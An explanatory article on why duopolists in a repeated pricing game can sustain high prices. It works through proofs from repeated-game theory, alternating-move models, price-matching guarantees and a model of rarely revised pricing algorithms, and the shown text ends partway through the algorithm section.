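# Why firms in a repeated pricing dilemma can end up with high prices: when the competitive price is always an equilibrium and when it is not

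## The pricing dilemma and why the competitive price always survives repetition

A duopoly is a market with two sellers. When their products are close substitutes, each seller can win customers by charging a little less than the other. If both cut their prices, both earn less than they would have at the higher price. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, treats this as a prisoner's dilemma.

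Sellers usually set prices week after week and can see what the other one did. Game theorists have studied such situations as repeated games since the 1950s. Their best-known finding is that two rivals with no contract between them can keep prices high if each expects a price cut today to reduce its profits later. A less famous result is that charging the low price forever is also an equilibrium, however patient the firms are, so the standard model allows high prices but doesn't guarantee them.

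In some other models, several of them about firms that hand their pricing to software, the competitive price is no longer an equilibrium outcome, and in a few the monopoly price is the only equilibrium price. Understanding what those models changed requires the standard result and its short proof.

### Two firms, two prices

Firms A and B sell competing products. Each chooses a high price, p_M, or a low price, p_C, without seeing the other's choice. Their profits for the round are as follows, with A's written first.

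| | B charges p_M | B charges p_C |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges p_M** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A charges p_C** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Slantchev (2004), in *Game Theory*, teaches the prisoner's dilemma with these numbers, and Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, apply them to a monopoly price and a competitive price. The M in p_M stands for monopoly. Together the two firms earn 4 if both charge p_M, 3 if one undercuts, and 2 if both charge p_C, so a single owner of both firms would charge p_M at each.

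Separate owners would each charge p_C. If B charges p_M, A earns 2 at p_M and 3 at p_C. If B charges p_C, A earns 0 at p_M and 1 at p_C. A therefore earns 1 more at p_C whatever B does, so p_C is a dominant choice for A, and the same holds for B. This makes (p_C, p_C) the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither firm gains by changing its own. For this reason, economists call p_C the competitive price, or the static Nash price. Firms can still sell above cost at this price, as they do here, where each earns 1. Prices above p_C are called supra-competitive, whatever caused them.

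### Playing it again and again

Economists call a single round of this kind the stage game. In the standard repeated game, the firms play it over and over, with no known last round. In each round they see all past prices and then set their new prices simultaneously. The history is the sequence of prices so far. A strategy specifies a price for the first round and a price after every possible history, including histories that the strategy itself would never produce.

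Firms value profit in the next round at a fraction δ of the same profit now, where δ is between 0 and 1 and is called the discount factor. They might do so, for example, because they are impatient or because the market might be gone by then. Earning 1 in every round is then worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). Economists usually multiply such sums by (1 − δ) to get the discounted average, which here is 1. This average is in the same units as the profit from a single round, so we can compare the two directly.

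A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if neither firm can raise its discounted average by switching to another strategy. Such an equilibrium can rest on a threat that a firm would never want to carry out, because a threat that works is never tested. Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out these threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including those in which a firm has departed from the plan (Maskin and Tirole 2001, *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*). There are infinitely many histories and alternative strategies, but a standard result, the one-shot deviation principle, makes it enough to check that no firm gains by departing once, after any history, and then returning to the plan.

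The lack of a last round is important. Suppose both firms knew that round 100 was the last. They would charge p_C in it, because neither could be punished later. Then nothing they did in round 99 could affect round 100, so they would charge p_C in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Slantchev shows that every Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end has this outcome.

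### The proof

If both firms charge p_C in every round, regardless of what has happened before, their strategies form a subgame perfect equilibrium for every value of δ.

1. Pick any history at all, and consider firm A as it sets its next price. B will charge p_C in this round. B chooses at the same moment as A, so A's choice cannot change that.
2. B will also charge p_C in every later round. Its strategy ignores the history, so A's price today has no effect on anything B does afterwards.
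3. A's price today therefore affects A's profit today and nothing else. Against p_C, A earns 1 by charging p_C and 0 by charging p_M.
4. If A departs once and then returns to the plan, its discounted average is (1 − δ) × 0 + δ × 1 = δ. Had it stuck to the plan it would have had 1. The departure costs it 1 − δ, which is positive for every δ below 1.
5. The history was arbitrary and B's position is the same as A's, so neither firm gains by a single departure after any history. By the one-shot deviation principle, that is enough.

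This argument depends very little on the numbers. Beyond the rules of the repeated game, it uses only the fact that p_C is a best reply to p_C. More generally, Modica (2025) proves in one sentence in *Notes for Repeated Games* that if everyone plays the same equilibrium of a stage game after every history, the result is a subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game. This holds for any stage game and any of its equilibria, whether or not the repeated game has a fixed end.

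Charging the competitive price remains an equilibrium however patient the firms are. With δ = 0.99, A would lose only about 0.1 in discounted average by charging p_M for ten rounds, and if B then joined it at p_M for good, A would gain nearly 1 per round. But in this equilibrium B does not join. It expects A to return to p_C in the next round, whatever A has done so far, and p_C is B's best price against that expectation. Meanwhile, B earns 3 in each round that A charges p_M. A foresees that B will not follow, so it keeps charging p_C.

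### How high prices become possible

Now let both firms follow a strategy known as grim trigger: charge p_M in the first round, keep charging it as long as both firms have always done so, and after any departure by either firm charge p_C for ever. If both keep to it, each earns 2 in every round. A firm that undercuts earns 3 once and 1 in every round after that, for a discounted average of

(1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 1 = 3 − 2δ.

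A firm that undercuts gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round. Undercutting does not pay when 3 − 2δ ≤ 2, that is, when the firm gives the future a weight δ of at least 1/2. Modica calculates this threshold with a formula that also works for other profits, dividing the gain from undercutting (3 − 2) by the gap between the undercutting profit and the punishment profit (3 − 1).

The threat also has to be believable. After a departure, both firms are supposed to charge p_C forever. The previous section showed that this is an equilibrium, so neither firm wants to break off the punishment. The high-price equilibrium therefore depends on the low-price one. In what follows, "collusion" means pricing above p_C that is sustained by rewards and punishments, whether or not the firms communicate.

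Small changes to the plan can stop it from being subgame perfect. Slantchev considers a naive grim trigger under which a firm punishes its rival's departures but ignores its own. Suppose B undercuts in the first round. A must then charge p_C for ever, but B has seen only p_M from A, so it must charge p_M in the second round. B earns 0 in that round and 1 in every later round, a discounted average of δ, but it could average 1 by charging p_C straight away. B would therefore not follow the plan after its own departure, so the naive version is not subgame perfect at any δ.

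Punishments do not have to last forever. The firms can charge p_C for a fixed number of rounds after an undercut and then return to the high price. One round is too few to deter undercutting, because the undercutter gains 1 now and loses 1 in the next round, and discounting makes that loss smaller than the gain. Two rounds are enough once δ reaches about 0.62. As the punishment gets longer, the threshold falls towards 1/2.

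Tit-for-tat starts at p_M and then copies the rival's last price. When both firms use it, an undercut sets off an alternation in which the undercutter earns 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. This stream averages 3/(1 + δ), which is no more than 2 when δ is at least 1/2, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium for those values of δ. After an undercut, tit-for-tat requires the victim to charge p_C, which starts the alternation. But the standard repeated game doesn't bind a firm to its strategy, and if the victim keeps charging p_M instead, it earns 2 in every round. It prefers this whenever δ is above 1/2, so with these profits the pair is subgame perfect only at δ = 1/2 exactly.

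Firms less patient than that charge p_C in every round of every equilibrium, at least when they do not randomise. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, describe a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold, where the players defect in every round of every equilibrium if δ is below 1/2 and many other equilibria appear at 1/2. In the pricing game, a firm can always secure 1 per round by charging p_C, so no punishment can push it lower. When both charge p_M, each gives up an extra 1 today, or 2 between them. Future high prices can raise their joint profit by at most 2 per round, from 2 to 4, which makes up for today's sacrifice only if 2δ ≥ 2(1 − δ), so δ must be at least 1/2. Taking turns at the high price requires the same patience. If the firms never both charge p_M, they share at most 3 per round, and the rival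 must get at least 1 of it. The remaining 2 makes up for the sacrifice of the firm charging the high price today only if δ is at least 1/2.

### Many equilibria and no way to choose

Grim trigger is one way to sustain one outcome. The more general result is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anybody published it. It covers every pair of average profits that the firms can reach by some mixture of price pairs over time and that gives each firm more than the amount its rival cannot stop it from earning, which is 1 in the pricing game. If δ is close enough to 1, some subgame perfect equilibrium delivers that pair of profits or comes as close to it as one likes. Fudenberg and Maskin proved this for all two-player games. The pricing game needs only an older theorem by James Friedman, which shows that firms can sustain any outcome they both prefer to a one-shot Nash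 equilibrium by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently.

The resulting set is large. The firms can earn 2 each, or take turns undercutting each other and average 1.5. They can also split profits unequally, for example by endlessly repeating a cycle in which both charge p_M for two rounds and only A undercuts in the third. If the firms are patient, this gives A about 2.33 per round and B about 1.33. Firm B accepts this because it would otherwise earn 1. Modica checks a similar case with different profits, in which one player earns almost five times as much as the other, and finds that it is an equilibrium when δ is at least about 0.77.

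Even a small model can have many equilibria. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) study a duopoly with three prices (the static Nash price, the monopoly price and the midpoint) in which each firm remembers only the last round. They find 101 different Nash equilibria as the discount factor varies. Play mostly settles at the static Nash price in 28 of them, at the middle price in 48 and at the monopoly price in 25. Of the 28 low-price equilibria, 27 also contain a grim trigger, with a high price that would last if play started there. The remaining one is the equilibrium from the proof, in which both firms charge the low price after every history.

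The folk theorem does not determine which outcome in this set firms will reach. Firms might settle on the equilibrium that suits both of them best, or on the simplest one, but the arguments for this come from outside the theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that in a long game with a fixed end and a small doubt about whether the other player is fully rational, one can still recover the entire set by varying the kind of irrationality, however small its probability. Economists had hoped that these assumptions would narrow the set.

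### When firms react only to what still matters

A more drastic way to shrink the set of equilibria is to restrict what firms may react to. Maskin and Tirole call a part of the history payoff-relevant if it affects the players' future profits or options. A Markov strategy depends only on the payoff-relevant part of the history. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which every player uses a Markov strategy.

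In the pricing game with simultaneous moves, profits in a round depend only on that round's prices, and the two firms always have the same two prices to choose from. Past prices therefore don't change the profits available from any pair of future prices. All histories of a given length are then equivalent, and a Markov strategy must prescribe the same behaviour after each of them. Step 2 of the proof now holds for every strategy the rival is allowed to use, because the rival's future prices cannot respond to today's. A firm's price today affects only its profit today, so p_C is dominant. Charging p_C in every round is the only Markov perfect equilibrium, at every δ. Recitation notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the general rule that the Markov perfect equilibria of a repeated game are the equilibria of the stage game, repeated each period.

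The Markov restriction rules out grim trigger because it relies on what Maskin and Tirole call bootstrapping, where each firm reacts to last month's undercut only because the other does. They defend the restriction partly because it gives the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality and usually leaves far fewer equilibria. They also report an objection that the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein made about bargaining, which applies to prices too. Even if a firm has charged p_M for seventeen rounds running, a rival in this equilibrium must still believe that it will charge p_C in the eighteenth. That looks more like a refusal to learn than simple behaviour. Maskin and Tirole answer that Rubinstein is describing players who are unsure of each other's preferences, which calls for a different model in which beliefs change. The reply seems fair as far as it goes, but it means that the Markov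 prediction is only as reliable as the assumption that the firms know each other's preferences well.

### A longer price list

Real firms choose among many prices, not just two, and economists who study pricing often work with whole numbers of cents. Suppose the two products are identical, each unit costs 2 to make, and buyers want 12 − p units at price p. All buyers go to the cheaper firm, and they split evenly if the prices are equal. A single seller would charge 7 and earn 5 on each of 5 units, or 25. The table shows what each firm earns when both charge the same price, and what one firm would earn by undercutting the other by one step.

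| Price both charge | Profit of each firm | Profit from going one step lower |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.5 | 24 |
| 6 | 12 | 21 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −11 |

When both firms charge the same price, anywhere from 4 to 7, either can earn more by undercutting the other. Both charging 3 is a Nash equilibrium of the single round, because the next price down is cost and a firm that raises its price alone sells nothing. Both charging 2 is also an equilibrium, since each firm earns nothing there and would still earn nothing if it raised its price alone. Unequal prices are never an equilibrium. Either the firm with the higher price sells nothing and would do better to match the lower price, or the firm with the lower price is selling at cost and would do better to raise its price to 3. Osborne (2017), in *Solutions to problems for Tutorial 2*, works through the same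 cases for general linear demand and finds the same two equilibria, at cost and one step above it.

The lower of the two equilibria is a little fragile because pricing at cost is weakly dominated, as Hasker (2026) observes in *A Critique of Continuous Models in Game Theory*. Another price, here 3, never does worse and sometimes does better. The upper limit is also fragile because it depends on demand rising as the price falls. If both firms charge 4, two steps above cost, a firm that undercuts to 3 goes from half the buyers at a margin of 2 to all of them at a margin of 1. Its profit rises from 8 to 9 only because the lower price brings in an extra unit of demand. If buyers took a fixed quantity at any price, both firms charging 4 would also be an equilibrium.

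The general version of the proof applies to each of the two stage-game equilibria, so charging 3 for ever and charging 2 for ever are both equilibria of the repeated game at every δ. The monopoly price can again be sustained only if the firms are patient enough. The formula from before gives a minimum δ of (24 − 12.5)/(24 − 4.5), or about 0.59, if the punishment is a return to 3, and about 0.48 if it is a return to 2. An industrial organisation lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the textbook condition for N firms with identical goods as δ ≥ 1 − 1/N, which is δ ≥ 1/2 for two firms.

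Multiple equilibria in the stage game can also sustain a high price when the game has a fixed end. The argument that unravelled the 100-round game needed a stage game with only one equilibrium, but here prices of 2 and 3 are both equilibria. Suppose the firms play four rounds and barely discount future profits. They can agree to charge 7 in the first round, then 3 in the last three rounds if nobody undercut, or 2 if somebody did. Undercutting in the first round gains 11.5 but then costs 3 × 4.5 = 13.5, so it is unprofitable, and the last three rounds are equilibria at either price. Modica cites the general theorem behind this, due to Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna.

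### Which step would have to fail

In the two-price game, step 3 of the proof compares 1 with 0, and no change in timing or patience alters that comparison. The steps that could fail are 1 and 2, in which B charges p_C forever, whatever A does. B can plan to do this, but the plan can be part of an equilibrium only if ignoring A is also B's best choice each time it sets a price. In the standard repeated game it is, because a price lasts for only one round. When B chooses again, A's last price no longer affects anyone's profit, and A is about to choose a new one.

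Lamba and Zhuk (2022), in *Pricing with algorithms*, point out that repeating the static Nash price is always an equilibrium in the standard model but not in theirs, where each firm sets its price by a rule that stays in force until a randomly timed revision. The competitive price p_C may stop being an equilibrium outcome once we drop the assumption that the firms choose at the same moment, that a choice expires before the rival chooses again, or that each firm chooses a single price rather than a rule for answering the other firm's price. Dropping just one of these assumptions may not be enough.

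## Proofs about prices that stay fixed for a while

In the standard repeated game, a price expires before the rival can respond to it. Maskin and Tirole's *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly, II* (1988) changes this by having two firms take turns. Firm 1 sets its price in odd-numbered rounds, firm 2 in even-numbered rounds, and each price lasts two rounds. When a firm sets its price, it therefore knows its rival's current price, and the rival will see the new price while it still applies. As in the longer price list, the products are identical and the cheaper firm gets all the buyers.

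With simultaneous moves, Markov strategies allowed only the competitive price, but here they allow other prices too, because the rival's current price affects profits and a firm may react to it. A strategy is a reaction function, which gives a price (or a random choice between prices) for each current price the rival might have.

Let π(p, q) be a firm's profit in a round when it charges p and its rival charges q. V(q) is the discounted profit of a firm that is about to move while its rival charges q. W(p) is the discounted profit of a firm that has p in force while its rival is about to move. Then

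V(q) = the maximum over p of [π(p, q) + δW(p)]

W(p) = the expected value of [π(p, r) + δV(r)], where r is the rival's reaction to p.

Two reaction functions form a Markov perfect equilibrium if each firm's reaction achieves the maximum in the first equation for every possible price q, including prices that never occur in equilibrium.

### Seven prices and two kinds of equilibrium

Maskin and Tirole give an example in which production is free, buyers want 1 − p units at price p, and firms can charge 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. The table labels these prices 0 to 6 and multiplies profits by 36 to get whole numbers. The monopoly price is 3 on this scale. The last two columns give the reactions in two equilibria, both of which exist when δ is close to 1.

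| Rival's price | Total profit at that price | Reaction in the stable equilibrium | Reaction in the cycling equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 or 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 or 5 |

In the stable equilibrium both firms charge 3 and earn 4.5 each per round. A firm that undercuts to 2 earns 8 in that round. Its rival then drops to 1, so the undercutter earns nothing in the next round. The undercutter can then go back to 3, but it makes no sales for one more round before the rival also returns to 3. Over the three rounds it earns 8, when it would have earned 13.5 by staying at 3.

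At a price of 1, each firm wants the other to raise its price first. A firm facing that price stays there with a probability of about 3/7 when δ is near 1, which makes its rival exactly indifferent between staying and raising. A firm that raises its price above 3 loses all its buyers to its rival, which stays at 3. Rivals follow a price cut but ignore a price increase, a pattern economists in the 1930s called a kinked demand curve. In the price war, each firm cuts its price to win back buyers and doesn't need to remember who started the war. Maskin and Tirole stress that the war is not a grim-trigger punishment.

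In the other equilibrium, prices keep changing. The firms undercut each other one step at a time from 4 to 0, stay there until one of them raises its price to 5, and then start again. A firm facing a price of 0 raises its own to 5 with a probability of about 0.7. This pattern is called an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth, who described it for firms with limited capacity, but here it occurs without a capacity limit. A firm undercuts because it expects its rival to undercut anyway. Over the cycle, the two firms together earn an average of about 4.67 per round, compared with 9 at the monopoly price.

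### How low profits can go

Maskin and Tirole prove general bounds for when prices are finely spaced and discount factors are close to 1. A stable price must yield a total profit of at least 4/7 of the monopoly profit if it is below the monopoly price, and at least 2/3 if it is above. Every price that meets these bounds is the stable price of some equilibrium, so the model still has many equilibria, but none has a stable price near cost.

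A weaker bound also covers price cycles. In any Markov perfect equilibrium, at least one firm earns an average profit of at least about a quarter of the monopoly profit. In a symmetric equilibrium, both firms do, so their joint profit is at least about half the monopoly profit. The seven-price cycle is close to this bound, since each firm earns about 2.33 and a quarter of the monopoly profit of 9 is 2.25.

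In one case of the proof, the quarter comes from how often a firm can undercut its rival. Suppose the firm raises its price to one step above the monopoly price, and the rival does not respond with a price below the monopoly price. The firm can then drop to one step below the monopoly price and take the whole market for a round. It can repeat this every four rounds, which gives it nearly a quarter of the monopoly profit per round. A separate calculation gives the same bound when the rival would respond with a price below the monopoly price.

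Only an additional assumption separates the monopoly price from other equilibrium prices. A price war hurts both firms, and Maskin and Tirole ask why firms that could talk would fight one when another equilibrium would make both better off. If they switched to that equilibrium, undercutting would no longer lead to a price war, and the original high price might not last. They therefore call an equilibrium renegotiation-proof if, at every price, no other Markov perfect equilibrium is better for both firms. With fine price steps and δ close to 1, exactly one symmetric equilibrium is renegotiation-proof, and its stable price is the monopoly price.

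The price war in that equilibrium is short. With the example's demand and prices in whole cents, a firm cuts its price to 7 cents if its rival's price is strictly between 7 and 50 cents, and otherwise charges the monopoly price of 50 cents. The result concerns which equilibrium sensible firms would agree on. The other equilibria, including those with price cycles, still exist, and firms that cannot coordinate a switch could remain in one of them.

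The results don't depend on a rule that forces firms to take turns. Maskin and Tirole also let each firm choose when to set a price, with the option of staying out of the market for a round. Symmetric equilibria with alternating moves remain equilibria under this change. Those with simultaneous moves do not, because firms that move together earn almost nothing and would rather skip a round so that they move at different times. The results also hold if each price lasts for a random length of time. Lamba and Zhuk draw on this kind of timing in their model of pricing rules.

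### Taking turns is not enough

The two-price game with profits of 2, 0, 3 and 1 behaves differently. Suppose the firms take turns and B charges p_C whatever A does.

If B charges p_C whenever it moves, A's best choice is also p_C. When B's current price is p_C, A earns 1 in each of the next two rounds by charging p_C, or 0 in both by charging p_M. When B's current price is p_M, A earns 3 and then 1 by charging p_C, or 2 and then 0 by charging p_M. In both cases, charging p_M earns A 1 less in each round and does not lead B to raise its price. The same reasoning applies to B, so both firms always charging p_C is a Markov perfect equilibrium at every δ.

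Taking turns makes a high price possible without grim trigger. Suppose each firm responds to p_M by charging p_M, and responds to p_C by charging p_C with probability 1/(2δ) and p_M otherwise. For any δ of at least 1/2, this is also a Markov perfect equilibrium, and firms that start at p_M can stay there. The simultaneous game has no such high-price Markov equilibrium, but both games have the low-price one.

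When two firms sell identical goods at cost, however, neither has any profit to lose by raising its price. Maskin and Tirole show that a stable price must therefore yield a profit. If one firm raises its price to a profitable level, the other can make money too, so it won't go straight back to cost. It will sometimes choose a profitable price, which the first firm can then match. A firm pricing one step above cost does have some profit to lose, but very little if prices are set in cents.

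Even when the steps between prices are large, a firm can earn back the profit it loses by raising its price. In the earlier example with prices from 2 to 7, charging 3 for ever was an equilibrium of the standard game, and each firm earned 4.5. Now suppose the firms take turns setting prices, and A raises its price to 7.

| Round | Move | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A raises to 7 | 0 | 9 |
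| 2 | B cuts to 6 | 0 | 24 |
| 3 | A cuts to 5 | 21 | 0 |
| 4 | B cuts to 4 | 0 | 16 |
| 5 | A cuts to 3 | 9 | 0 |

In the sixth round B also returns to 3, where both firms started. A has earned 30 over five rounds instead of 22.5, and B has earned 49. If δ is close to 1 and both firms expect the price to fall gradually back to 3, cutting by a single step is the best reply at each stage, so A's increase is profitable. The price falls slowly because B earns more by slightly undercutting A than by dropping all the way to 3. In the two-price game B has no intermediate price to choose, so its best reply to A's increase returns the price to p_C immediately, and A never recovers its loss.

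Both firms charging the low price can remain an equilibrium even when undercutting the high price is unprofitable. In *Practices That (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Coordination*, Salop (1982) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm earns 100 when both charge the high price and 70 when both charge the low one, while a lone undercutter earns 140 and leaves its rival with −10. He then reduces the undercutter's profit to 90. Both firms charging the low price is still a Nash equilibrium, but Salop argues that it is not credible. If one firm openly raised its price, the other would follow at once to earn 100 instead of 90, and the first firm can foresee this.

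His argument assumes that the second firm expects the first to stay at the high price. If instead the firms take turns and each expects the other always to go back to the low price, following the increase would bring the second firm 100 in this round and −10 in the next, while staying low would bring 90 and then 70. The second firm therefore stays low for any δ above 1/8, so always charging the low price remains a Markov perfect equilibrium even in this easier game.

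### Replies before anyone buys

Undercutting can also fail because the rival has time to respond before any customer buys. In 1986, Dale Stahl studied markets where firms can revise their prices before trade begins. Farm and Weibull also studied such markets in *Perfectly flexible pricing in a homogeneous market* (1987), as did V. Bhaskar in two later papers.

Bhaskar (2007), in *The Kinked Demand Curve*, explains how this changes the old theory. If rivals respond so quickly that profits in the meantime don't matter, a firm charging a low price could try an increase and withdraw it if nobody followed. Knowing this, its rivals would have a reason to follow as long as the price was below the monopoly level.

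In his 1988 model, two firms can repeatedly lower their announced prices until neither wants to cut further. The following example uses a simplified version with the price list from 2 to 7. A announces first, B announces second, and each may then cut in turn.

1. Suppose both firms have announced 4 and A cuts to 3. If B stays at 4 it sells nothing, and if it cuts to 2 it earns nothing. B therefore matches 3, and A ends up with 4.5 instead of 8. In the one-round game A would have earned 9 from this cut, but now B responds before A sells anything.
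2. The same is true at every higher common price. The rival matches any cut, and both firms then earn less, so neither firm cuts.
3. If A announces 7, B can announce 7 and earn 12.5, or announce 6, see A match it and earn 12. B announces 7.
4. If A announces anything below 7, the final price can't be higher than that, and A earns less than 12.5. A therefore announces 7.

No firm is indifferent at any point that matters, so the monopoly price is the only subgame perfect outcome. The argument also works for the two-price game. If A announces p_M and B answers with p_C, A also cuts to p_C and B earns 1, instead of the 2 it would have earned by announcing p_M. So always charging p_C is no longer optimal for B after A has announced p_M, and the second step of the proof for the standard game fails. *The kinked demand curve revisited* (Sen, 2004) also describes the 1988 result as a unique subgame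 perfect equilibrium with a high common price.

The order of announcements matters. Bhaskar also presents a variant of a model by Ehud Kalai and Mark Satterthwaite in which firms announce prices simultaneously and then choose final prices no lower than the lowest announcement. With the same list of prices, both firms end up charging the lower announcement. Announcing 7 is then never worse than announcing 3, and it is better if the rival also announces more than 3. But if the rival announces 3, announcing more than 3 changes nothing, so both firms announcing 3 is still an equilibrium. The model has a unique prediction only because it excludes weakly dominated strategies.

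Farm (2013), in *Price Formation in Consumer Markets*, describes the rule in Bhaskar's 1989 paper, under which announced prices take effect only after every firm has repeated its announcement. Any firm can block a set of prices by changing its own announcement, so no firm profits from a surprise undercut. Farm notes that if both firms prefer the same price, it is a Nash equilibrium for each to announce that price first and then copy the rival's last announcement. But the rule alone doesn't force prices up, because if B announces p_C every time, A can do no better than announce p_C too.

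These models do not always predict the price that maximises joint profit. When the firms' costs differ moderately, each firm prefers a different common price, and Bhaskar's two-stage variant leads to the lowest of these. If A's unit cost is 2 and B's is 4, A would like both to charge 7 and B would like both to charge 8, so the price is 7. Capacity can also lower the price. *Pricing and price competition in consumer markets* (Farm, 2016) considers a large firm whose small rival can sell all it wants at the going price. The large firm gets only the remaining customers, so it prefers a lower price than a monopolist would. The more the rival can supply, the lower that price is.

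A more serious limit is the assumption that nobody buys before the rival responds. Suppose both firms charge 7, one cuts to 6, and a fraction f of sales happens before the other matches. The undercutter earns 24f + 12(1 − f), which is more than the 12.5 it would earn by staying at 7 if f is above 1/24, or about 4%. In the two-price game, f would have to be above 1/2. So with identical goods, even a short delay could make the result fail, unless the firms also care about later rounds.

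### Price-matching guarantees

A shop that promises to match any lower price responds automatically to a rival's price cut. The promise applies at the moment of sale, so a customer who finds a cheaper offer elsewhere can get the same price without switching shops. If both firms in the two-price game make this promise and all customers use it, their profits depend on the posted prices as follows.

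| | B posts p_M | B posts p_C |
|---|---|---|
| **A posts p_M** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **A posts p_C** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The payoffs 3 and 0 no longer occur, because the firms never sell at different prices. It is still a Nash equilibrium for both firms to post p_C, since a firm that posts p_M alone has to match p_C and still earns 1. But posting p_C is weakly dominated, because a firm that posts p_M instead never earns less, and it earns 2 if the other firm also posts p_M. Even a small chance that the rival will post p_M therefore makes p_M the better choice. Without the guarantee, that chance would make undercutting more attractive.

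A guarantee from one firm is not enough. If only A gives one, B has no reason to undercut A, but A can still earn 3 by posting p_C while B charges p_M.

*Are Low-Price Compromises Collusion Guarantees?* reports that in laboratory duopolies with differentiated products, prices converged quickly and fully to the collusive level when the experimenters imposed price matching. When participants could choose whether to offer price matching, almost all did, and prices came very close to that level. People therefore seem unlikely to settle on the weakly dominated equilibrium, at least in a market this simple.

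*Do Price-Matching Guarantees with Markups Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* (Pollak, 2017) studies a guarantee introduced in German petrol retailing, in which the seller promises to charge no more than the lowest competing price plus a markup. In the model, firms set prices one after the other, and average prices are at the monopoly level if the first firm's guaranteed markup is below a threshold. A laboratory experiment supported this prediction.

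The result changes when firms choose price and output at the same time. *Output Decisions and Price Matching* finds that the option to match prices then leads to the Cournot outcome, the one that results when firms compete by choosing quantities. With two firms, the Cournot price is normally above the competitive price but below the monopoly price. An experiment confirmed this, and in markets with many firms price matching made consumers better off.

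## Proofs about pricing rules that are rarely revised

Unlike a price-matching guarantee, which ties a firm to one simple rule, pricing software lets a firm adopt almost any rule. *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (Salcedo, 2016) studies two rivals that use such software and can change their rules only occasionally. Salcedo concludes that pricing algorithms "not only facilitate collusion but inevitably lead to it", meaning that the firms' joint profits end up close to those of a monopolist.

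### A game that lasts two days

His introductory example uses the two-price game with profits of 2, 0, 3 and 1. The firms sell for two days. Each starts with a rule that sets its price on both days, and the price on day 2 may depend on what the rival charged on day 1. On each day, a firm has probability μ of getting a revision opportunity, which lets it see the rival's rule and replace its own.

If the firms simply set a price each day, both would charge p_C on both days because they know which day is the last. Each would earn 2 over the two days, for a combined total of 4.

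Now suppose firm 1 adopts tit-for-tat but starts with the low price p_C on day 1, then copies firm 2's day-1 price on day 2. Firm 2 gets a revision opportunity on day 1 and reads this rule, so it knows that firm 1 will copy its price on day 2 unless firm 1 gets to revise its rule first. The table compares two plans for firm 2, using its best possible outcome under the first and its worst under the second.

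| Firm 2's plan | Day 1 | Day 2, firm 1 keeps its rule | Day 2, firm 1 revises | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_C on day 1 | 1 | at most 1 | at most 3 | at most 2 + 2μ |
| p_M on day 1, p_C on day 2 | 0 | 3 | at least 1 | at least 3 − 2μ |

Charging p_M first is better whenever 3 − 2μ is greater than 2 + 2μ, that is, when μ is below 1/4. With μ = 0.1, for instance, firm 2 expects at least 2.8 from starting high and at most 2.2 from starting low. It gives up 1 on the first day because firm 1's rule will very probably make up for it on the second. When μ is above 1/4, these bounds don't determine which plan is better.

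If firm 1 uses tit-for-tat and firm 2 charges p_C on both days, firm 1 earns 2, the same as if it always charged p_C. If firm 2 charges p_M on either day, firm 1 earns at least 3. Firm 2 has a probability μ of revising on day 1, and if it does, it will charge p_M. Firm 1 can therefore expect at least 2(1 − μ) + 3μ = 2 + μ. Firm 2 can expect the same if it uses tit-for-tat. If the firms together earned 4 or less, at least one of them would do better by switching to tit-for-tat, so they earn more than 4 in every subgame perfect equilibrium.

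The guaranteed gain is small. At μ = 0.1 the firms together earn at least 4.2, while they would earn 8 from two days at the monopoly price. Even when firm 2 responds to tit-for-tat as firm 1 hopes, it undercuts on the last day, so each firm earns 3 once and 0 once. The example rules out competitive profits but doesn't show that prices reach the monopoly level, which requires a longer game.

The gain also disappears if revisions are impossible. At μ = 0, neither firm can ever respond to a rule it has seen. Both firms always charging p_C is then an equilibrium again, because no other rule earns more against a rival that always charges p_C.

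### Customers, automata and revisions

The full model has no last day. Customers arrive one at a time and at random, following a Poisson process with average rate λ, so the average gap between them is 1/λ. The chance that one arrives in the next minute is the same however long the firms have already waited. Firms can charge any price from zero upwards.

Each firm's rule is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. In each state the firm charges a fixed price, and the rival's price determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat in the two-price game needs two states, one for p_M and one for p_C. After each sale the automaton moves to the state that matches the rival's last price. Grim trigger also needs two states, but the automaton never leaves the p_C state once it enters it. With more states a firm could, for example, punish an undercut for ten customers and then return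 to the high price.

The firms choose their first automata simultaneously. After that, each gets chances to revise at an average rate μ, independently of the other firm and of the customers, so an automaton serves λ/μ customers on average before its owner can replace it. A firm that revises knows which automaton its rival is using. Lamba and Zhuk explain that in this model a firm uses the time between revisions to decipher its rival's rule, so a low μ can also mean that deciphering takes a long time. Whether a firm could really do this is disputed. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, notes that understanding another algorithm can be hard, especially when each has to reason about the other's reasoning.

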